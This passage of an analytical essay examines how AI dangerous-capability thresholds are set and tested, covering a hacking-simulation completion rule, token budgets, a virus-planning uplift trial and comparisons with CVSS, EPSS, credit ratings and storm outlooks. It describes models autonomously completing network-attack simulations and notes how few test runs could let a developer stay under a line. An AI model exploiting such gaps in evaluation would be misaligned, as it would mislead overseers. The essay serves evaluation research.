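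Anterola and colleagues decide whether a success rate is distinguishable from zero using the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to find the true success rates that fit a given number of successes. If the true rate were at the lower end of the usual 95% interval, a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. The model crosses the threshold if that lower end is above zero. They chose this rule so that the label would not depend on one lucky attempt.

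The label still depends on the cutoff. If a model succeeds once in ten tries, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is the value of p for which 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, which is 0.25%. The lower end is also above zero for one success in a thousand tries, because a model whose true rate is zero never succeeds. Requiring the lower end to be above zero is therefore the same as requiring at least one completion.

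The chance of seeing at least one completion depends on the number of tries as well as on the model:

| True completion rate | Chance of crossing in 5 tries | In 10 tries | In 60 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 95% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Anterola and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no line partly because a specific rate, such as 5%, would be harder to defend. But the number of tries implies a specific rate. A model has an even chance of crossing the line if its true rate is 12.9% with five tries, 6.7% with ten, or 1.1% with sixty. They want testers to set the number of tries beforehand so that no one can change it after seeing the results. Someone still has to justify that number, and a company that wants to stay below the line has a reason to choose a small one.

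### What a handful of runs can show

The published results for The Last Ones leave a lot of room for luck:

| Model | Completions | True rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.25–44.5% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, second report | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
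| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Anterola and colleagues compare Mythos Preview's 6 of 10 with GPT-5.5's 2 of 10, but these scores come from different rounds of testing. In the first round, reported in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 3 and GPT-5.5 scored 2. In the second, described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, they scored 6 and 3. Even the gap between 6 and 2 could be luck. If two equally capable models completed eight runs between them, chance would split the eight at least that unevenly about 17% of the time.

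Under the proposed rule, chance doesn't change either model's label, since both crossed the cutoff in both rounds. A 25% cutoff would have given GPT-5.5 a different label in each round.

The zeros are weaker evidence than the run counts suggest. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.5 at 0 of 15 and GPT-5.3 Codex at 0 of 10, but a chart in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* shows that each model had only five runs with the full computing budget. The other runs stopped at a tenth of that budget, which has never been enough for any model to finish the simulation.

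Opus 4.5 completed 11 of the 32 steps on average, so its true rate is very unlikely to be near 52%. The rule ignores this partial progress, which matters in the case of Kimi K3.

Three days after Anterola and colleagues' proposal, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), first published their results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it "significantly below" the leading models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulation on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps and finish in six or seven out of ten attempts. But because Kimi K3 finished once, the rule would give it the same label as those models.

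Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, almost the same as Kimi K3, but never finished, so it would stay below the cutoff. If both models had a true completion rate of 5%, they would get different labels 48% of the time after ten tries each.

There is still a good argument for counting a single success, because it proves that the model can do the task. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's one completion that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help, once it has access to the network. An attacker may also be able to try repeatedly, and at a true success rate of 10%, 22 tries give a 90% chance of at least one success. But defenders of a real network might notice the failed attempts, whereas the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

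"At least one completion" is therefore a reasonable early warning, but on its own it can't separate Kimi K3 from the leading models. Anterola and colleagues also propose higher cutoffs for more advanced abilities, which could separate them.

### The computing budget

The result also depends on how much computing a model may use on each try. Testers measure this in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and the proposal sets the limit at 100 million per try.

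AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. If the proposal had set the budget at 10 million, every model would have scored zero and none would have crossed the threshold. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million, so its true ability is probably higher than its score. Anterola and colleagues make the budget part of the rule because they accept that a model with no completions at this budget might succeed at a larger one.

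AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. At an 80% success rate, the best current models' time horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. If this pattern continues, a cutoff that uses a fixed token budget will understate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last.

The same number of tokens also costs different amounts for different models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could run DeepSeek's model about 71 times. DeepSeek's model was much weaker in this test, but if a capable model were available at that price, its completion rate would understate the danger.

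AISI now tests models at several budgets and looks for the point where the score stops rising. This gives regulators a better basis for a label, but it costs more.

### A near miss at 1.97

The same difficulty arises in trials with people. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial in which PhD-level experts wrote plans for reconstructing a difficult virus. Some had help from Claude, while the control group had only the internet. Before the trial, Anthropic decided that it would be an important warning sign if the Claude group's average score was more than twice the control group's, or if its plans averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

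| Model | Average score with Claude | Ratio to control group | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Opus 4.5 missed the first cutoff by 0.03. Anthropic's written account of the trial gives neither an interval for the ratio nor the number of participants, so readers can't tell how much of the result was due to chance.

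The ratio implies that the control group scored about 0.339. If it had scored 0.333, the ratio would have been just over 2. One or two participants performing worse than usual could account for a difference that small.

Such a ratio can be imprecise. Suppose, for illustration, that each group had ten people whose scores typically differed from the group's average by 0.15. The 95% interval for a ratio of 1.97 would run from about 1.4 to 2.7. With 100 people per group, it would still run from 1.8 to 2.2. To tell 1.97 from 2, Anthropic would need more than 4,000 PhD-level experts in each group, which isn't feasible.

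The length of the trial also affected the ratio. Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic rightly compared each model with the control group from its own trial, but this doesn't fully remove the effect of the different lengths. People with more time can do better without AI, which lowers the highest ratio a model can reach. If the top score is 1 and the control group scores 0.5, the ratio can't exceed 2, even with perfect plans.

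The result was clearer for the second line, since 5.8 critical failures is well above 4.5. Anthropic also considered both lines highly conservative, because a single critical failure would probably ruin a plan. It concluded that Opus 4.5 had not reached the company's next biological threshold, though the case for ruling this out was less clear than it would have liked. The 1.97 was only one piece of evidence for that conclusion.

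### Ways to handle noise, and what they cost

One remedy is to compare the cutoff with one end of the interval instead of the best estimate. Which end to use depends on who should bear the burden of uncertainty.

Suppose a regulator sets a cyber cutoff at a true completion rate of 5% and labels a model only when the lower end of its interval is above 5%. A model tested ten times would need at least three completions. Kimi K3 would stay below the cutoff, and GPT-5.5 would cross it on its second report but not its first. False alarms would be rare, but a model with a true rate of 20% would go unlabeled 68% of the time with ten tries. The rule also rewards testing less, because fewer tries widen the interval and reduce its lower end.

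If the regulator uses the upper end instead, the company has to show that the rate is below 5%. Ten tries are not enough, because even ten failures are consistent with a true rate of 31%. The company would need 72 tries without a single completion, which would cost about $6,100 at $85 each. Mathur reports a median of $429 per successful run for GPT-6 Astra on AISI's harder simulation, and 72 runs at that price would cost about $31,000. Either sum is small for a company that trains frontier models. False alarms are a more serious problem, because a model with a true rate of 1% would complete at least one of the 72 tries, and so fail the test, about half the time.

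Another remedy is a buffer, a zone below the line where a company takes some action before a model reaches the line. Anthropic used one for an automated test of virology tasks. The company ruled out the level of concern if a model scored below 50%, treated the model as having reached that level if it scored above 80%, and required more evaluation for scores in between.

A buffer leads to either extra testing or unnecessary protections. If Anthropic had treated any uplift ratio above 1.8 as a warning, both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4 would have triggered it. Opus 4 came out six months before Opus 4.5, and the plans people wrote with Opus 4 contained more than eight critical failures on average.

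Anthropic adds a hidden buffer by testing several versions of a model and reporting the best score on its automated biology tests. The highest of several noisy scores is usually above the model's true level. If five versions all have a true level of 78% and each result has a typical error of 3 points, the best score will average about 81.5%, above the 80% cutoff. This is cautious, but it makes scores hard to compare between companies that test different numbers of versions.

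Some regularly updated labels change back and forth even when the true level stays the same. The invented government office rated a company "High" from 75 points upwards. If the company's true level is exactly 75 and each quarter's result has a typical error of 3 points, the label will be "High" in about half the quarters and "Medium" in the rest. The office could instead give the "High" label at 75 and remove it only below 70. The result would then be low enough to remove the label in only about 5% of quarters.

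The drawback is that two companies with the same score can have different labels. A company that falls to 72 from "High" keeps that label, while one that rises to 72 from below is still "Medium". A company that really has dropped to 72 would also wait four quarters on average to lose the "High" label.

A separate exit line matters even more if a company can ask for a retest. A model with a true completion rate of 20% has an 11% chance of failing all ten tries. If the company can keep asking for new sets of ten, there is about an even chance that the model will fail every try in at least one of the first six sets. The regulator can prevent this by counting all the tries together.

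Fixing the number of tries in advance closes a similar loophole, because testers who may stop whenever they like can stop after ten failures and report zero, or continue until something succeeds. But with a fixed number, testers may waste runs on a question they have already answered. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that ends testing once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. On ordinary benchmarks, the tool saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores.

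AISI warns that stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare, so the tool requires more data when the estimated rate is below 1%. Under the "at least one completion" rule, testers can safely stop at the first success, because no later result can change the label. However, if they plan 60 tries but stop after ten straight failures, their chance of seeing a success from a model with a true success rate of 5% falls from 95% to 40%.

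### Cutoffs chosen with hindsight

A cutoff usually performs better on the data used to choose it than on new data. Suppose a regulator has test scores for 20 AI systems, ten of which were later involved in serious incidents, and the scores are unrelated to the incidents. The regulator tries every possible cutoff and keeps the one that best separates the two groups. On average, that cutoff will classify about 62% of the 20 systems correctly, but only 50% of new systems. With only six systems, three of them involved in incidents, the best cutoff will classify about 68% correctly on average. Serious AI incidents are rare, so regulators would be working with small numbers like these.

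Medical statisticians have known for decades that choosing the cutoff with the most impressive statistical result produces too many false findings. Barrio and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Altman and colleagues that showed this. Two years later, Faraggi and Simon proposed cross-validation, in which researchers choose the cutoff on one part of the data and test it on the rest. Barrio and colleagues' own method adds a penalty for each cutoff it estimates, on top of the usual penalty for model complexity. With their 543 patients, an extra group has to improve the fit twice as much as it would under the standard formula.

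The proposed cyber line was also chosen with hindsight. Anterola and colleagues knew that no model had completed the simulation before 2026 and that two had done so that April. Their line perfectly separates the old models from the new ones, as any line drawn between two known groups would. They also argue that OpenAI and UK AISI saw a meaningful change at the same point, but this argument rests on the same two models. UK AISI and CAISI have since reported completions by more models, including Kimi K3, which falls on the same side of the line as clearly stronger models.

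Dividing the data, as Faraggi and Simon suggest, was hardly possible with only two positive cases. A regulator could instead publish the cutoff, keep it unchanged for a year and check how well it classifies the models released in that time.

### Lines relative to a reference

Most of the cutoffs so far have been fixed scores or success rates on a test. A regulator can also compare each system with a reference. When MLCommons, an industry consortium, launched its AILuminate safety benchmark in 2024, it based most of its grades on how often a chatbot gave unsafe answers compared with reference models.

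Suppose a reference chatbot gives 40 unsafe answers to 10,000 test questions and a new one gives 18. The new chatbot's rate is 0.45 times the reference's, so it qualifies for the top grade if that grade requires less than half the reference's rate. It would also qualify under an absolute limit of 25 unsafe answers.

If the organisers then switch to harder questions and both chatbots give twice as many unsafe answers, the new chatbot gives 36 and fails the absolute line, although it hasn't changed. Its ratio to the reference is still 0.45, so it keeps its relative grade. This is the main advantage of a relative line, since test designers have to change their questions regularly as models improve.

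But a relative cutoff can move even when the test stays the same. If the organisers switch to a better reference that gives only 30 unsafe answers, the ratio rises to 0.6 and the new chatbot loses the top grade. If the reference is bad, a system can earn a good grade while doing a lot of harm. A ratio is also noisier than a single count, because both numbers vary by chance. For 18 against 40, the 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.78, so we can't be confident that the true ratio is below 0.5.

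Human performance can also be the reference, as in Anthropic's trial with the virus plans. On a test of virology questions, Anthropic set the cutoff at the experts' average of 22.1%, and Opus 4.5 scored 47.7%. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, a model had to match people on four separate parts, and Opus 4.5 beat them on three.

Requiring success on every part makes the cutoff much harder to reach than it sounds. A model as good as people on all four parts would have about an even chance of beating them on each, and so only a 6% chance of beating them on all four. Anthropic's trial with the virus plans had the opposite bias, because crossing either of its two cutoffs counted as a warning.

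## How well have categories predicted outcomes in fields with long records?

A cutoff can come from human experts' scores, a reference chatbot or a panel's judgement. However it is set, its labels are useful only if the cases on either side of it turn out differently. Checking this takes many labelled cases and enough time to see their outcomes. Software security, corporate lending and storm forecasting have had both.

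### Testing a set of bands

An analyst first defines an event, such as a company failing to pay its debts, and a period, such as one year. The analyst then groups all cases by the category each had on a given date, ignoring later revisions. The event rate for each category is the share of its cases that had the event within the period.

Suppose an agency's labels lead to these invented event rates:

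| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1% | 4% | 16% |
| Second year | 0.25% | 1% | 4% |

The labels rank risk correctly in both years, so they discriminate well. But "High" in the second year carries the same risk as "Medium" in the first, so readers can't work out the probability from the label alone. If the agency had announced that "High" meant 16%, its forecasts for that band would have been well calibrated in the first year and four times the actual rate in the second.

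### Why most warnings about rare events are false

When an event is rare, most warnings can be false even if the warning system has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If 1% of cases have the event, then 10,000 cases include 100 events, and the system gives a warning for 90 of them. It also gives a warning for 10% of the other 9,900 cases, which is 990 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,080 warnings, or about 8%, are right.

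In general, with hit rate h, false alarm rate f and base rate b (the share of all cases that have the event),

share of warnings that are right = h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

The same system does much better or much worse when the base rate changes:

| Base rate | Events in 10,000 cases | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 50% |
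| 1% | 100 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

At a base rate of 1% and a false alarm rate of 10%, catching every event would raise the share of correct warnings only to 9%. To make half the warnings correct, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.9%.

The warnings are still informative. Only ten of the 8,920 cases without a warning have the event (0.11%), so a case with a warning is about 74 times as likely to have it. By the cost-loss rule, anyone whose protection costs less than 8% of the loss it prevents should act on a warning, even though most warnings are false.

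Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the system is right in about 90% of all cases, while a forecaster who never issued a warning would be right in about 99%.

### How experts' opinions become severity bands

FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer-security teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces the scores used to assign software flaws labels such as "High" and "Critical".

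For version 3, members of FIRST's working group sorted a set of real flaws into five levels of severity and gave each level a range of scores. They then wrote an equation meant to put every flaw in its range. It uses eight facts about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a password and whether the attack requires a user to do something. The equation sometimes missed the range, so the specification allows for errors of up to half a point.

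In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, a 2022 NIST report, Mell, Spring and colleagues checked how well the equation reflects its makers' views. Twelve experts from the working group compared 66 types of flaw that together account for 90% of those in the National Vulnerability Database. The official scores differed by 0.13 points on average, and by at most 0.40, from the closest set of scores that fully agreed with the experts' combined view. The equation therefore reflects its designers' opinions, but the comparison can't show whether those opinions match what attackers do.

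FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes a more elaborate procedure. The system allows about 15 million combinations of characteristics, far too many for volunteers to rank, so the group sorted them into 270 sets. Experts compared pairs of sets and chose the more severe one in each. The group turned these choices into a ranking with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rate players. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 100 points means that an expert would pick the higher set about 64% of the time.

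Five of the group's more than 30 members marked the boundaries between bands on the ranked list, such as where "High" ends and "Critical" begins, and the group averaged their choices. It then fitted the sets into the scores available in each band, keeping the old lines at 4.0, 7.0 and 9.0 so the new labels would be compatible with the old ones. None of these steps used records of which flaws attackers later exploited.

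### What attackers did

FIRST also hosts the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, or EPSS, which estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model produces a new estimate every day for every published flaw. Its developers train it on attacks recorded by security companies' sensors and on more than a thousand facts about each flaw, including its CVSS characteristics. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS does not attach category names to its probabilities.

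The first version of EPSS forecast exploitation within a year of a flaw's publication. The paper that introduced it, *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), includes counts for each CVSS cutoff, which give these rates when sorted into today's bands:

| CVSS band | Flaws | Exploited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (9.0–10.0) | 813 | 69 | 8.5% |
| High (7.0–8.9) | 1,960 | 104 | 5.3% |
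| Medium (4.0–6.9) | 3,468 | 94 | 2.7% |
| Low (below 4.0) | 309 | 9 | 2.9% |

Attackers exploited "Critical" flaws about three times as often as "Medium" ones, so the bands are broadly in the right order. "Low" flaws had a slightly higher rate than "Medium" ones, but too few were exploited for the difference to mean much. However, attackers exploited fewer than one in ten "Critical" flaws, and three quarters of the flaws they did exploit were in lower bands.

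The developers of EPSS tested its third version in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023). They scored all published flaws as of 1 December 2022 and counted which ones attackers targeted over the next 30 days. They then compared rules for choosing which flaws to fix:

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws covered |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7.0 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% |
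| EPSS probability of 8.8% or more | 7.3% | 82% |
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | About 15% | 33.5% |
| Highest EPSS probabilities | About 15% | 90.4% |

The last two rows are closest to the choice companies face, because companies on average fix only about 15% of their open flaws in a month. CVSS still put flaws in roughly the right order, since those with a score of 7.0 or more were a little over three times as likely to be attacked as the rest. But that band contains more than half of all flaws, so it doesn't help a company decide where to start.

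Jacobs and colleagues also found that the EPSS probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies. They cite a Brier score of 0.0162 as further evidence, but this is less impressive than it looks because attackers targeted only about 4% of flaws that month. Forecasting 4% for every flaw would have scored about 0.04, so the error of EPSS was roughly 60% lower.

Even a good forecast produces many false alarms at such base rates. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024), a study by the firm that developed the EPSS model, compares fixing the top 21% of flaws ranked by EPSS with fixing the top 21% ranked by CVSS. The EPSS ranking covers 93% of the exploited flaws, and the CVSS ranking covers 37%. Yet only 16% of the flaws fixed under EPSS would have been attacked in the following month, compared with 7% under CVSS.

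### A harder test with new flaws

The tests so far come from people who build EPSS, and the tests include old software flaws that attackers have used for years. According to the Cyentia Institute, most of the flaws attackers exploit in any month are ones they have exploited before. A forecast can therefore do well partly by predicting that known attacks will continue.

*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) covers 38,368 security flaws published between mid-March and December 2025. It reconstructs each flaw's CVSS and EPSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication. Over the following 180 days, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added 40 of the flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

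If a company could examine only 5% of the flaws, or 1,919, a random choice would include, on average, two of the 40 that CISA later listed. The 1,919 flaws with the highest CVSS scores included five of the 40, and those with the highest EPSS probabilities included 16. CISA later listed only 11 of the flaws published in the first quarter of 2026. The CVSS shortlist included four of them and the EPSS shortlist included three. Those counts are too small to show which system was better. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were on neither shortlist.

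This test put EPSS at a disadvantage because its developers designed it to forecast attempted attacks within 30 days, which is not what CISA's catalogue records. CISA may also miss some exploited flaws. Still, fewer than one in 100 flaws on the EPSS shortlist for 2025 later entered the catalogue.

The CVSS shortlist also depended heavily on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws were tied at 9.8, with only 1,678 places left for them. Martinuz and Ceravolo chose the flaws published earliest, which filled 87% of the list. Other ways of breaking the tie would have given from three to nine of the 40, still well short of 16.

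Scores can also depend on who assigns them. A week after one flaw was published in December 2025, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside provider. At 30 days, Martinuz and Ceravolo used a newer National Vulnerability Database score of 8.8, which moved the flaw from "Critical" to "High" and off the CVSS shortlist. Over the same period, its EPSS probability rose from 3.5% to 63.8%, and CISA listed the flaw in March 2026.

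The practical meaning of a probability can also change. When the developers of EPSS built version 4, they added thousands of flaws that criminals use in ransomware and other malware. Empirical Security's *EPSS* explains that, as a result, the same cutoff selects a different share of flaws in version 4 than in version 3. A company that had promised to fix every flaw above 10% would have had a different workload after the update without changing its policy.

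### Severity is not likelihood

Defenders of CVSS can fairly object that it was never meant to forecast the outcome used in these tests. FIRST describes the base score as a measure of "Severity, not Risk" and warns against using it alone to assess risk. A flaw that would let an intruder take over a hospital's computers is severe even if nobody has tried to use it yet. Of the factors that make up expected harm, CVSS is closer to the harm from a successful attack, while EPSS estimates the chance of an attempt.

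EPSS doesn't estimate damage, so a company that relied on it alone might fix a flaw that attackers often probe but that does little harm. CVSS has optional parts that adjust its score for current threats and the importance of the affected computer. FIRST considers the adjusted score much closer to risk, but public databases usually provide only the basic score, so users have to adjust it themselves.

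The objection has two weaknesses. First, many organisations do use the score as a forecast. The Cyentia Institute notes that security and compliance standards commonly recommend fixing every flaw that scores 7 or more. Second, the claim that the score measures severity also needs testing. Researchers would have to check whether attacks through "Critical" flaws cause more damage than attacks through "Medium" ones, but the study by Mell and colleagues compared scores only with expert opinion.

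### Credit ratings keep their order but not their meaning

Rating agencies have a much longer record. S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) covers companies worldwide from 1981. It groups them by their grade on 1 January of each year and counts how many defaulted by the end of that year. Grades from AAA to BBB are "investment grade" and the rest are "speculative grade".

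| Grade | Average default rate, 1981–2024 | Lowest year | Highest year | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0% | 0.38% | 0% | 0% |
| A | 0.05% | 0% | 0.38% | 0% | 0.22% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0% | 0.99% | 0% | 0.55% |
| BB | 0.56% | 0% | 4.24% | 0.20% | 0.76% |
| B | 2.93% | 0.25% | 13.84% | 0.25% | 10.87% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 0% | 49.46% | 15.24% | 49.46% |

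The average default rate rises at every step down from AAA. The order also holds in most individual years. Among BB, B and CCC/C, the only exceptions were 1981 and 1982. BBB companies defaulted more often than BB companies in 1997, 2011 and 2019, but no more than two investment-grade companies defaulted in any of those years.

The default rate for a single grade is much less stable. B-rated companies were more than 40 times as likely to default in 2009, after the financial crisis, as in 2007. Their default rate in 2009 was higher than the 9.02% rate for CCC/C companies in 2005. An investor could use the grades to compare two companies in the same year, but would be badly wrong to assume that a B always means a 3% risk of default.

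S&P Global Ratings describes its ratings as a view of the "rank-ordering" of default risk, and by that standard they have performed well. It never promised a fixed default rate for each grade, so a bank that needs a probability, for instance to decide how much money to set aside for losses, has to combine the grade with a forecast of the economy.

S&P Global Ratings uses the Gini ratio to measure how well its ratings rank companies by default risk. The ratio is 100% if every company that defaulted had a lower rating than every company that didn't, and zero if the ratings are no better than chance. The average for one-year forecasts is 82.9%, which means that if one picks a defaulter and a survivor at random, the defaulter had the lower rating about 91% of the time, counting ties as half.

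The ordering weakens over longer horizons:

| Horizon | All companies | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 82.9% | 80.4% |
| 3 years | 75.1% | 70.4% |
| 5 years | 71.7% | 63.9% |
| 7 years | 69.2% | 59.7% |

Over longer periods, companies with high ratings have more time to get into trouble, and the horizon matters most at the top of the scale. No company that began a year rated AAA has ever defaulted in that year, but the average five-year default rate for AAA companies is 0.34%, according to S&P Global. Testing AAA over only one year would therefore suggest that it meant no risk.

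The same rating can also mean different levels of risk in different markets. The five-year default rate of AAA ratings in structured finance (securities backed by pools of loans such as mortgages) has been 3.49%, about ten times the five-year rate for AAA corporate ratings, although the two records start in different years.

Results also depend on what counts as a default. S&P Global Ratings includes distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company gives its creditors materially less than it originally promised. These made up 59% of the 145 defaults in 2024, and without them the total would have been about 59.

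Ratings look more predictive when they are measured closer to default. Of the 130 companies that had a rating at the start of 2024 and defaulted that year, about 75% were in the CCC/C category on 1 January, and about 92% were in it by the time they defaulted. Reporting only the second figure would overstate how much warning the ratings gave.

### Storm outlooks combine likelihood and severity

In the US Storm Prediction Center's outlooks, a 15% chance of damaging wind is "Slight" but a 15% chance of a tornado is "Enhanced".

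Two risk levels can have the same event rate even if every forecast is perfect, because the levels reflect how destructive a hazard is as well as how likely it is. A tornado, for example, is usually worse than a strong gust of wind. An analyst who compared only event rates would mistake the matching rates for an error. To test the levels, the analyst would have to count damage or deaths in each one.

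The event rate at a level can also change when forecasters' skill does not. "Enhanced," for example, includes both a 15% and a 30% chance of an ordinary tornado. Suppose that in one year forecasters give 1,000 places a 15% chance and another 1,000 a 30% chance, and that both probabilities are exactly right. Tornadoes then occur near 450 of the 2,000 places, or 22.5%. If the next year's mix is 1,600 places at 15% and 400 at 30%, the rate falls to 18%, although the forecasts are just as accurate.

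The Storm Prediction Center publishes the probabilities behind its risk levels, so its forecasts can be tested. An analyst can collect every place that had a 15% tornado forecast, whatever its risk level, and check whether tornadoes came within 25 miles of about 15% of them. The same test isn't possible for a rating agency's B or for "High" on the CVSS scale, because neither label comes with a probability.

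### What made prediction possible

Jacobs and colleagues trained the third version of EPSS on 192,035 published flaws and 6.4 million records of attempted exploitation over six and a half years. By contrast, S&P Global Ratings has 44 years of records but still too few defaults among its highest grades to tell in any one year whether AA is safer than A.

Feedback also has to arrive while people can still use it. In the Cyentia Institute's study, Jay Jacobs, who created EPSS, compares feedback to golf, where players improve by seeing where the ball goes. The developers shortened the EPSS horizon from one year in the first version to 30 days because companies plan repairs around monthly cycles. The change also makes it possible to check each forecast after a month, whereas a storm forecaster gets the result within a day.

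The feedback then has to lead to revisions. The developers of EPSS have rebuilt it four times. Version 5, released in June 2026, is 23% better than version 4 at ranking exploited flaws above the others on the same data, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. The company helped create EPSS, so it isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can download past scores and repeat such comparisons. S&P Global Ratings keeps the same grades but changes which companies have them. In 2024 it upgraded 9.6% of companies and downgraded 5.8%. CVSS, by contrast, kept its cutoffs at 7.0 and 9.0 when version 4.0 replaced version 3.

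Jacobs and colleagues also tested EPSS on data they had not used to build it. They trained the final version on records through October 2022 and tested it on attacks in December. This guards against the inflated results that come from choosing a cutoff with hindsight.

Finally, the warning should not change the outcome that the test counts. A low credit rating can make borrowing more expensive and so help to cause the default it predicts. Conversely, if people respond to a warning by preventing the event, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. Storm forecasts avoid both problems because they can't change the storm's path. EPSS largely avoids them because its developers count any attempt that the sensors record, even if the attack fails or the targeted computer doesn't have the flaw.

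## How well have AI categories predicted what followed?

AI companies have issued few labels that anyone can check, and most of them are recent. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023. The company first treated a model as "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026 and first called one "Critical" that September. Companies also act on their labels in ways that change what happens next, whereas storm forecasters cannot change a storm.

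### What could count as an outcome

Later incidents are the most direct evidence of whether a label was right, but they are rare and depend on who can use the model. Epoch AI judges in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the strongest hacking models have so far mostly helped defenders, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict who can use them. If anyone could download those models, their capability labels would be the same, but there would probably be more attacks.

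Independent tests produce results sooner, and they suit labels that describe what a model can do. But outside testers often use the same kinds of task as the company, so they can repeat its mistakes. Analysts can also judge the model on real work, for example by asking whether a client would pay for what it produces. A company may also revise its own label, which suggests that the first one was wrong, though the same company has then made both judgements.

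Safeguards make incident counts especially hard to interpret. Suppose ten "High" models would cause 20 incidents a year without safeguards, and ten "Medium" models would cause five. If the "High" label triggers safeguards that prevent 90% of incidents, the "High" models cause two and the "Medium" models still cause five. Someone who only counted incidents would conclude that the labels were reversed.

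One way to avoid this problem is to study models with their protections switched off, as companies do when they measure a model's full ability. The most informative incident so far happened during such a test.

### Biology: a precaution that no event has tested

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the company's first biological threshold. In one trial, people who used Claude to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high as a control group. Anthropic had set its line for that trial at five times the control group's score, so it added the protections when the result was about half that.

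Epoch AI pointed out that year that the fivefold threshold itself was puzzling. The control group scored 25%, so reaching the threshold would have required a score of 125%. If 100% was the top score, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high as the control group.

In April 2025, OpenAI expected its models to reach its "High" level for biology soon, and in June it described the stronger safeguards and tests it was preparing. It applied the safeguards when it released GPT-5 that August, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

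No publicly known event since then shows whether either company was right. One would expect a quiet year if the models could not give enough help, if the protections worked, or if nobody with such a plan tried to use the models.

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute shows that a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the level of risk. Its biology experts estimated a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe with more than 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They raised that estimate to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of experts on a test of practical virology. Superforecasters raised theirs from 0.38% to 0.7% under the same condition.

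If the experts were right about the increase, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would fall only from 98.5% to 92.7%. Someone who began by thinking the lower and higher risk estimates equally likely to be right would need to see about 250 years without a catastrophe to consider the lower one 20 times as likely.

Tests offer somewhat better evidence. On the same virology test, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, about twice the expert virologists' average, and beat 94% of them on questions in their own fields. A year later, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio examined a much stronger model, GPT-5.6, before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), SecureBio concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, despite important weaknesses in its judgement.

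These results make the 2025 precautions look reasonable, but they don't show that the 2025 models had crossed the threshold, because answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it.

### The July break-in

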